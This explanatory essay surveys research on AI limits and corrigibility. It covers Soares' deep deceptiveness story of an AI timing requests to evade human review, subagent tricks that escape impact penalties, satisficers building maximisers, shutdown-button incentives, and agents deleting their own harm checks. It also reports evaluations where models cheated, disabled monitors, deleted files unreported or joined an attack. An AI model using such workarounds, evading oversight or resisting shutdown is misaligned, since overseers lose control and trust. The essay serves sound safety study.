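Developers might train a system to avoid a whole kind of thought instead of penalising particular plans. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares described how general reasoning could bypass such an aversion, a problem Soares calls deep deceptiveness.

In the illustration, an imaginary AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any line of thought leading towards deception. The AI notices that the laboratory takes disproportionately long to start on longer instructions. This is because people review them first, but the AI can't pursue that idea, since thinking about how to avoid review is a step towards deception. From the delays alone, it estimates a more than 1% chance that its next message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. It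 investigates this as it would any other obstacle. It finds that the delays also depend on how unfamiliar the instructions are and seem to have something to do with the operators. The mechanism then starts shutting down its thoughts.

A separate monitoring process detects only that some work has stalled. It tries translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there, a technique that has solved many other problems. It represents the laboratory as a network in which some points stand for operators and the numbers on the links stand for how carefully each operator checks. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so short ones.

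This plan evades human review without triggering the mechanism, which has never had to work on abstract networks. Making the mechanism work on such networks could damage the AI's ability to plan routes or play strategy games.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to reason quite differently. The general claim is that if deceiving the operators would serve an AI's goals, this is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at discovering and using facts can reach it in many ways. Developers can train a system to avoid the obvious ways without making it less useful, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would cripple it. If Soares is right, success in training a weak system not to deceive people is little evidence of how stronger systems will behave.

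Soares sees two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could build an AI whose goals really wouldn't be served by deception, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless techniques are combining into a deceptive plan.

One commenter replied that the aversion in the story is too crude. Suppose a classifier judges whole plans and also recognises attempts to get around it, such as a plan to think hard about how to get the results of deception without technically deceiving anyone. The AI would then avoid looking for workarounds and would be unlikely to find one by accident. But the commenter also thought that a more capable AI would routinely reframe problems and search by brute force, so the classifier might meet plans in forms it had never learned to judge, and could fail even though the AI never tried to get past it. The commenter still hoped that a robust classifier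 could translate each plan back into familiar terms and examine it from several angles.

In the example of the three plans, this reply means penalising a plan for what it does, however the system describes it. The variant is then worth 48, so the intended plan scores highest. But the system chooses whichever plan scores highest, so a classifier that recognises 99% of variants still fails if the system finds one in the other 1% that is worth more than 70.

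Another commenter suggested giving the AI a desire to be honest that it endorses on reflection. It would then use its intelligence to stay honest, for example by checking whether its own plans might mislead someone, so its aversion to deception would improve as its understanding did. The reply was that such an AI could be harder to correct. If its developers told it that it wasn't being helpful, it might answer that it had thought about this and disagreed. The commenter acknowledged this danger and said it applies to any desire an AI endorses, unless that desire includes accepting correction. It is also unclear how to train such a desire, because in practice training penalizes an AI for deceiving people only when it gets caught.

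Learned dispositions can generalise beyond the training cases, as the habit of changing tools did in the locked-chest experiments. But that habit helped the model win, whereas an aversion to deception has to generalise to situations where deception would help the model.

### Do most goals make limits a problem?

Developers may not know what goals a system has learned, so the argument also depends on limits obstructing most goals. The usual reason to expect this is a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists several things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use more computers,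 so a limit on its computing power is an obstacle.

Bostrom notes, however, that intelligence and technology take time and effort to acquire, so an agent may prefer to do without them. He adds that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces equally powerful rivals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes whether unchanged goals belong on the list, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

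The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. The claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources may mean that having them would be useful to it, or that pursuing them would be rational. Usefulness is easier to show, but predictions about behaviour depend on whether the pursuit is rational.

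Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random, with no outcome more likely to please it than any other. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are more than two options or several stages, the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence.

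The bias towards later choices can be large. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first day's prize only 10% of the time.

Similar reasoning gives a rough idea of how often a limit would get in an agent's way. If an agent can bring about 100 outcomes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, a limit that excludes 5 of them rules out the favourite 5% of the time, and one that excludes 95 rules it out 95% of the time.

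Gallow warns against reading too much into these biases. A bias towards having more choices later isn't a bias towards survival. For example, an agent that gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette may prefer playing to a safe option that ends the game. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action likely. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

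*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds more truth in the thesis. It defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there. An agent that removes a limit and can still do everything it could do before gains power in this sense.

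Most real choices involve giving up one ability to gain another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options, "exclude" and "promote". "Exclude" lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. "Promote" lets the agent pick one outcome to have a probability of ½ and gives the other three ⅙ each.

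| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with "exclude" | Chance of a good outcome with "promote" |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | ⅚ |
| Likes only one outcome | ⅓ | ½ |

An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy prefers "exclude", while one whose goals are hard to satisfy prefers "promote". Predicting which option an agent is more likely to take therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

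This gap in the ranking matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little for an agent among many strong rivals, where seeking power has risks and other drawbacks. Tarsney doesn't calculate how much more likely an agent is to choose more power, except where it is certain to do so, and leaves open what happens if agents are averse to seeking power.

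### What would help and what an agent will do

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A prediction of catastrophe requires the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

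Thorstad also criticises the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking, a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. Turner's group start with any assignment of rewards to situations and consider every way of swapping the rewards among them. Roughly, if one action keeps more situations within reach than another, at least as many of the swapped versions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually counts as a single situation that an agent can never leave, so most versions favour avoiding it.

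In a simplified version, suppose shutdown is one of ten final situations, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent then prefers shutdown 10% of the time. Thorstad proposes replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. With 91 of these and nine other situations, the agent prefers to enter the harmless network 91% of the time. Either this works and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all 91 as much the same, and counting situations was never a good way to predict its behaviour. The rough calculation about limits that exclude 5 or 95 outcomes has the same weakness, since it depends on how one counts outcomes.

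Thorstad's deeper objection is that swapping rewards is a poor way to learn about the agent that developers actually train. Most ways of rearranging a decent person's values would favour some crime, but that doesn't mean the person was close to being a criminal. Training on human text and feedback doesn't select values at random either. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence of how agents behave when carrying out tasks, since a model's answer about what it would do may differ from what it does.

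Arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that the existing accounts don't support dangerous convergence.

These objections weaken the case for predicting catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone, but they are less reassuring to someone who relies on a particular limit. An agent with no wish for power can still break a rule to finish a task. In such cases the developer or user has supplied the goal, so there is no need to guess what random goals would favour. The remaining uncertainties are whether a workaround exists and whether the agent has strong enough reasons not to use it.

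### How much risk a workaround is worth

An incentive can exist and still be too weak to affect what an agent does. In the example of the three plans, suppose the variant is still worth 98 and the intended plan 70, but there is a probability *p* that operators catch the system using the variant, which leaves it with 0. The variant is better when

98 × (1 − p) > 70

which means when *p* is below about 29%. If a more capable system can get 95 from the intended plan, the variant is better only when *p* is below about 3%. An aversion that takes 30 points off the variant removes the incentive even when there is no chance of getting caught.

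Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the pressure to use a workaround. A more capable system may find variants that operators are less likely to notice, which lowers *p*, but it may also do the intended task so well that it has little to gain from a workaround. The net effect depends on the task, on oversight and on the aversions that training has produced.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

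In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training, including training for good behaviour, substantially affect how often a model cheats. When asked about their attempts, models described them as wrong less than half the time, which is a reason not to rely on answers like GPT-4o's.

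Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, covers more ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
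| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability alone does not determine how often agents cheat. If it did, the strongest models would be near the bottom of this table, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable public models, are near the top. Fable 5.2 also cheated at the same rate as Opus 5.5, a less capable model. Rates can vary widely within one company, and those of Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight.

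The spread suggests that training matters a lot, but the table can't separate the effect of training from that of capability. The companies with the most capable models may also work hardest to prevent cheating. Stronger models may cheat less because they can do these tasks properly, so they could cheat more often on harder ones. They may also be better at recognising a test or at cheating in ways the test doesn't detect. A better experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way and give each one tasks that are equally hard for it.

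A low rate can still matter when agents do a lot of work. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and runs are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. AISI also points out that harm could grow even at the same rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in a security test had communicated with one another and that many had joined an attack on an outside company.

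Evaluators can't tell from a model's cheating rate why it cheats. An agent might compare plans and choose a workaround because the rule is in its way, as the argument from instrumental pressure implies. It might also repeat a habit that was rewarded in training, even if the habit doesn't help with the present task. Evaluators could try to tell these apart by changing how much the agent gains from cheating. If it cheats less when the intended method becomes easy, and more when the workaround becomes more valuable, it is responding to the incentive. If its cheating rate hardly changes, habit is the better explanation, and removing the incentive won't stop the cheating.

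## Limited agents that build unlimited ones

A limit on an agent's own actions may not cover what it builds. If a company forbids an AI agent from sending more than ten emails a day, the agent can write a program that sends ten thousand without breaking its own limit. The company could extend the limit to everything the agent creates, but it would then have to define what counts as creating something. Most work on this problem consists of proofs and examples about very simple agents, not experiments on trained ones.

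### Agents that settle for enough

A *maximiser* chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by probability. If it values paperclips, it will make as many as it can. A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough, so it has no reason to make more or to keep recounting those it has.

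Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If U is the utility and E its expected value, then

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

When a satisficer and a maximiser choose differently, the satisficer's choice never has the higher expected utility, so replacing the satisficer with a maximiser can't lower expected utility unless others punish maximisers. If a good plan is hard to work out and a maximiser is easy to build, the satisficer can build one and leave the planning to it. Commenters on the essay added that a satisficer that can't change its own code could build a separate maximiser, which might carry on after the satisficer had reached its target.

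The inequality shows that a satisficer may accept a maximising successor, but not that it prefers one. A commenter supplied a case in which it does. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips is about to play a game. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and then ten if it turns those down. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss its expected utility is

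½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would wait for the ten, and its expected utility is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximiser reaches the target, so the satisficer should become one or send one in its place. This holds only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. The satisficer must also make its choices one at a time, because if it could settle its whole strategy in advance, it would plan to refuse the nine and need no successor. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer of this kind would often act like a maximiser anyway. A commenter replied that it would still be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it could choose freely among the strategies that reach the target.

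Other commenters objected that the argument depends on how one defines a satisficer. Armstrong compares the target with expected utility. One could instead cap the utility itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, and have the agent maximise E(min(U, 9)). A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected utility of 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it, but to the capped agent it is worth only nine millionths of a paperclip. A maximiser of U would choose this gamble over a certain nine paperclips, so the maximiser would be a bad successor for the capped agent.

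Armstrong answered that the capped agent is already a maximiser of a bounded utility, and that the rest of the dispute was about words. The capped agent isn't clearly safer, because it can never be completely sure that it has nine paperclips and so can always gain a little by checking again.

### Adding an upper limit

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explains why satisficers are so permissive. Raising a plan's expected utility never makes it less acceptable to a satisficer, so if any plan is acceptable, a maximiser's plan is too. This doesn't hold for an agent that wants its expected utility to stay within a range.

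Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action, chosen at random, will become unavailable, and the agent decides beforehand which action to pick from each pair that could remain.

| Strategy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
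| Circular | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.0 |

The circular strategy prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0, which no utility maximiser would do. Of the eight strategies that don't use chance, only this one and its reverse fall within the range. This agent therefore has a reason not to hand the decision to a maximiser of U, which would overshoot the range. A companion essay, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, adds that such an agent can still turn into a maximiser of something else. If nothing is uncertain, it could maximise a quantity that equals 1 when U is within the range and 0 otherwise.

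The range applies only to an average, which is a serious weakness. A 50% chance of a plan worth 10 and a 50% chance of achieving nothing also average 5, so the agent could build a maximiser and toss a coin to decide whether to switch it on. Armstrong acknowledges that the design allows an extreme plan as long as the agent mixes it with enough deliberate inefficiency. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later project that starts from a similar goal, making the expected value of some variable equal to a target. That goal alone would also permit the coin toss, so any protection against it must come from further rules about how the agent reaches the target.

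### How a subagent escapes an impact penalty

Other designs try to limit an agent's side effects. In *attainable utility preservation*, which the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proposed, the agent pays a penalty when an action changes what it would be able to achieve:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the designers use only for measurement. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty. Seizing a power station would make an agent better at almost any goal, so the penalty should discourage this even if nobody thought to forbid it.

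Armstrong found a way around the penalty and illustrated it in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* with a robot on a grid. The robot's task is to reach a blue button, and the one auxiliary goal is for any robot to step on a red button as soon as possible. A robot d squares from the red button could earn γ^d on this goal, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.43 from eight squares away and 0.90 from one. Walking towards the red button therefore increases the robot's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal, which incurs a penalty.

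Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot can then proceed as follows:

1. It assembles a second robot, without legs. This doesn't affect how soon the first robot could reach the red button, so the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants done. The first robot could still reach the red button just as soon, so the penalty is still zero.
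3. It attaches the legs and switches the second robot on. The calculation assumes that the first robot would now head for the red button. With two turns' head start, it would get there without any help or interference from the second, so the penalty is again zero.
4. From then on, the first robot does nothing. Its action is now the same as the baseline, so the penalty is zero at every step, whatever the second robot does.

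In more complicated settings, the agent can program the subagent to act freely unless the agent starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, in which case the subagent must hold the agent's ability at its old level. The agent never pursues one, so the subagent always acts freely.

Designers can extend the comparison several steps ahead, which helps if they assume that the agent does nothing during those steps. The agent really is doing nothing, so the subagent can't tell the imagined future from the actual one and has to behave well in both. If the designers assume any other behaviour, the subagent can watch for that behaviour and act freely when it doesn't occur.

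A stricter baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The second robot can still take a shortcut past the red button while the first stays eight squares away, because the penalty depends only on the first robot's ability. But this works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the first robot could shout "go south" and have the second step on the red button, the first robot's ability would have risen and it would incur the penalty. The second robot also has to stay off the red button. The penalty was meant to limit what the agent is able to do, but it now limits only what the subagent does, which is a weaker constraint.

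Penalties for losing ability are harder to escape. Suppose there is only one pair of legs. If the first robot gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can give them to a subagent that obeys its orders, because it could still get the button pressed, but this doesn't let it become weaker than the penalty allows.

Armstrong compared attainable utility preservation with two other penalties. Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing the ability to bring about states of the world, and "twenty billion questions" penalises it for changing any of a very large number of measured quantities.

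| Penalty | Compared with doing nothing for one step | Compared with doing nothing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | A subagent neutralises it | A subagent mostly neutralises it |
| Relative reachability | A subagent neutralises it | Holds |
| Twenty billion questions | A subagent neutralises it | Holds |

An agent can exploit the gap without a subagent, because a penalty on what the agent could do later shrinks whenever it restricts its own future actions. If the robot could disable its ability to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without becoming any more able to step on it. A subagent gives the agent finer control over such restrictions.

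Armstrong worked out these examples by hand in a tiny world with one auxiliary goal. With many goals, a subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage this, since it only needs to incur a smaller penalty than it would by acting itself. But the examples don't test whether a trained agent would discover the strategy.

### Measuring ability at the agent's own task

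Turner responded by dropping the separate auxiliary goals and measuring the agent's ability to earn its own task reward, R. Agents usually gain power to get better at their own tasks, so designers most need to watch this ability. If they measured ability on a separate goal, an agent might become far better at earning R while its measured ability stayed the same.

Let V_R(s) be the most reward an agent in state s could expect if it maximised R alone, and V_P(s) the most it could expect from R minus the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so in every state

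V_R(s) ≥ V_P(s)

The agent maximises the penalised reward rather than R. By the inequality, its ability to earn the penalised reward (V_P) can't exceed its measured ability to earn R (V_R), so designers who limit V_R also limit V_P. A subagent that kept V_R low to avoid the penalty would also prevent the agent from getting better at its task, even though that improvement was the reason for building the subagent.

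Turner then changed the design further so that it ignores reward the agent earns immediately, penalises only increases in V_R, and divides the increase by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. In a small grid world, the agent disabled its off-switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original design, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised one.

The inequality covers ability, but the agent can avoid the penalty because it is measured against doing nothing. Once a subagent exists, the original agent can do nothing forever and incur no penalty. It still has to build the subagent without incurring one, and Turner describes how it could. Suppose the subagent could be ready on turn 10. The agent programs it to hold the agent back for one turn if it is ready on turn 10, and then to start maximising R on turn 11. If the agent pauses during construction, the subagent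 is ready on turn 11 and starts at once. Working and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward. Building the subagent doesn't appear to increase the agent's ability on any turn, although the finished subagent increases it greatly.

Armstrong concluded that an agent can undermine the penalty whenever it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and Turner largely agreed. The gap had survived every revision of the method. Turner saw this as some evidence that the problem is hard, but not strong evidence, because earlier objections to the method had turned out to have fixes. Turner has since also criticised the assumption that a reward function gives a trained system its goal, arguing that rewards shape a system's behaviour during training and that the system may not be trying to maximise them at all. If so, we can't infer much about how such a system would behave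 from either the loophole or the repair.

### Making successors accept shutdown

Designers could also require from the outset that an agent's creations accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its normal task until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. It should also build only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands.

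The difficulty starts with the agent's own button. Suppose the task is worth 10 points if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. The agent can give up 1 point of task value to change that chance to 10% or 90%.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
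| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent values shutdown too little, it uses resources to prevent it, and if it values shutdown too much, it uses resources to cause it. Leaving the button alone is best in the middle row, where the agent values both outcomes equally. But an agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down has no particular reason to give its successor a button.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception and for building agents without shutdown buttons because of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around its penalties, even if the search is likely to fail. They knew of no design that met all their requirements.

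### Five ranked components

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes one. Its utility has five components, in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects, with a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing the task

The agent adds the components together with weights far enough apart that gains in the lower components can't make up for a loss in the top one. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions in the simplest case, where the safety components and the value of the task all lie between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first component from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points. Truthfulness, low impact and the task can add back at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so waiting is always better.

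Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises this sum exactly will wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth and choose the message with the least impact. In a real system, the components would be learned and therefore slightly wrong. For that case, Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible at least once in T rounds:

P(violation) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

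ε combines the errors in learning and planning, γ is the discount factor, and C falls as the gaps between the weights grow. The bound is proportional to the error but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = ⅓, the sum in brackets is 29,524 after ten rounds. If C is 1, the error would have to be below about one part in three million to guarantee a risk under 1%. The real risk could be far smaller, but the theorem soon gives no useful guarantee as tasks get longer.

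The proof also works only if the agent discounts the future steeply. Otherwise, later rewards could outweigh the safety components now. Nayebi gives ⅓ as the largest discount factor γ that works without clipping the rewards, but the stated conditions appear to be stricter. Under them, every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that sum, so γ would have to be below 1/9. Such an agent would be nearly myopic, valuing a reward two steps away at most about 1% as much as an immediate one.

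The theorem covers successors because Nayebi defines "spawn", the action that creates them, as passing on all five components unchanged. The proof therefore shows that a copy with the right values behaves well, but not that the agent will create only such copies. An agent might write an ordinary program that is itself an agent, without using "spawn". The version Nayebi published in February 2026 adds a penalty if the agent's own values change, but the penalty doesn't cover the values of a separate program.

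The requirement to wait for approval gives some protection, since a person could refuse to let the agent build something unsafe, but that person has to recognise the danger. Nayebi gives an example of a fully corrigible agent that does harm because its overseer approves everything.

### A reward for accepting changes

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, first released in October 2025, Hudson (2026) starts from any ordinary goal and changes the reward so that the agent accepts updates to the goal, including shutdown. The first step seems to go the wrong way, because it lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on sabotage, such as disabling the signal. The new reward is then

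R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q is the agent's own prediction of how much long-term reward the action would bring under the original goal if it refused every update. The agent gets this amount immediately, whether it refuses or accepts, and accepting earns a small bonus, δ. In an invented example where δ is 0.5, a robot can walk straight to a target and risk a shutdown signal on the way, or first detour to disable the signal.

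| Plan | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10.0 |
| Disable the signal, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9.0 |
| Disable the signal, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Like MONA, this method trains an agent only on immediate reward, but the foresight comes from the agent's own predictions rather than from an overseer.

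Hudson's experiments support the basic version. In a grid world where crossing a tile triggered a shutdown signal 90% of the time, agents trained this way shut down in 89% of runs in one version of the test and 92% in another. Agents trained by the four other methods did so in fewer than 10%. Hudson also put the idea into the prompts of three language models. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and they faced shutdown if a monitor caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time with an ordinary goal and 1.0% with the transformed one. None of these experiments involved an agent that builds another agent.

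To cover successors, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf, and subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an agent whose goal is not corrigible in the same way. The penalty is larger than the full range of Q's values, so no gain on the task can make up for it. Hudson proves that the agent will then create only agents that accept updates and pass the same property on to anything they create. Hudson also proves that this does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update, but the measure of performance includes the penalty. If the best way to do the original task is to build an unsafe agent, the agent will do worse on that task.

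The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the world responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. It also assumes that sabotage has some downside for the agent. If an agent can block an update without any downside, the new reward gives it no reason to refrain. The most demanding assumption is that designers already have a list of all the actions that create unsafe agents.

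### Recognising an unsafe successor

The recursive version bans ways of creating unsafe agents one at a time, although Hudson argues against using that approach for ways of blocking an update. Hudson leaves a full definition of the banned actions to later work and suggests that, in the short term, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. An agent could avoid everything on that list by prompting an existing model to pursue such a goal.

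An agent is also hard to define. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that gets a job done by pushing a boulder past the red button. The boulder can't change course because of its momentum, and a simple subagent can't because of its program. A rule that covers the subagent but not the boulder has to draw a line between them, and a capable agent could build something just on the permitted side.

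Nayebi proves that no method of inspecting new programs can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, Nayebi defines an agent that does something forbidden if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. Predicting this agent's behaviour requires deciding whether the program will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. The result doesn't rule out checking particular agents, or allowing only kinds that are easy to check, though Nayebi doubts that people would accept such a restriction.

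Nayebi also describes a check that covers a limited number of steps. It runs the agent many times in simulation, estimates how often the agent breaks the rules, and passes it if the estimate is below a quarter. An agent that breaks the rules in 10% of runs would therefore usually pass. The check also can't detect a successor that starts breaking the rules only after the check is over.

Designers could let an agent create only programs from an approved list, as Arbital recommends for plans in general. They would then have to decide which other actions amount to creating a program. For example, an agent that advises a developer on how to train the next model doesn't run any code itself, but its advice may determine what that model is like.

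## What happens when a system can change itself

An agent that can edit itself may be able to remove its own limits, which building another agent would leave in place. Mathematical models describe what an ideal agent would do with this ability, and experiments have studied language-model agents that rewrite their own memories, tools and weights.

### Actions that edit the agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will follow from the next step on. In a second version of the model, the second part sets the agent's next utility function instead. The agent can make any edit at any time, which is more power than a real system is likely to have.

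One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a steady reward of r per move has a total discounted value of r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

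| Agent | Judges later moves by | Expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy, even after an edit | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will really have | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit because its future self will rate every position as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that this edit is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any situation. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is to survive so that the high ratings continue. The ignorant agent doesn't account for the fact that an edit will change how it plays, so it rates both options equally and may damage itself by accident.

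Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. For an action that has some effect on the world and installs a next policy π′, it calculates

value = expected [utility now + γ × (value of what π′ will do later)]

and uses its current utility function for both terms. If π′ would play worse chess in some position that could come up, the second term is smaller, so the agent prefers a policy that plays well. The same holds at the next step and every step after it. Edits that don't lower the expected utility, such as faster code, remain available, and the designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

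Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved the weaker result that an agent keeps its policy if it only makes changes that are strict improvements. His result depends heavily on that assumption, which would also keep an ignorant agent from changing. Everitt and colleagues' theorem holds regardless of how the realistic agent chooses between equally good edits.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do. It doesn't rule out cheating by altering the chess program to report a win, which changes the agent's input but not its utility function. The theorem also holds when the goal is mistaken. If the designers got the utility function wrong and try to change it, a realistic agent will resist.

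### A limit that is not part of the goal

By the theorem, every later policy will be optimal under the agent's original utility function. A structural constraint is often outside that function, for instance in a few lines of code that block an action when its predicted harm passes a threshold. The agent's reason for protecting its goal may then also be a reason to delete those lines.

This is an inference from the model. Everitt and colleagues do not prove it, but they describe a close parallel. Designers often make agents explore, which means sometimes trying an action that looks worse in order to learn more. Exploration rules typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

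In an invented example, an agent completes 80 tasks if it keeps its harm check and 95 if it removes the check, but removing it takes as long as two tasks. Without the check, the agent also commits three harmful acts.

| Plan | Tasks completed | Harmful acts | Value if only tasks count | Value if each harmful act costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Remove the check | 93 | 3 | 93 | 63 |

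A realistic agent removes the check if its utility function counts only tasks. If the function also counts the harm the check is meant to prevent, the agent keeps the check and would defend it against other people's edits. But the designers then have to define that harm correctly, and they may have added the check because they couldn't define it.

The inference holds only if the check sometimes blocks the action that is best for the goal but does not block the edit itself. The edit must also carry little risk for the agent. In this example, a 14% chance that operators shut the agent down before it completes anything would cancel the gain. The model also describes ideal maximisers, but a trained system may not be maximising any fixed quantity.

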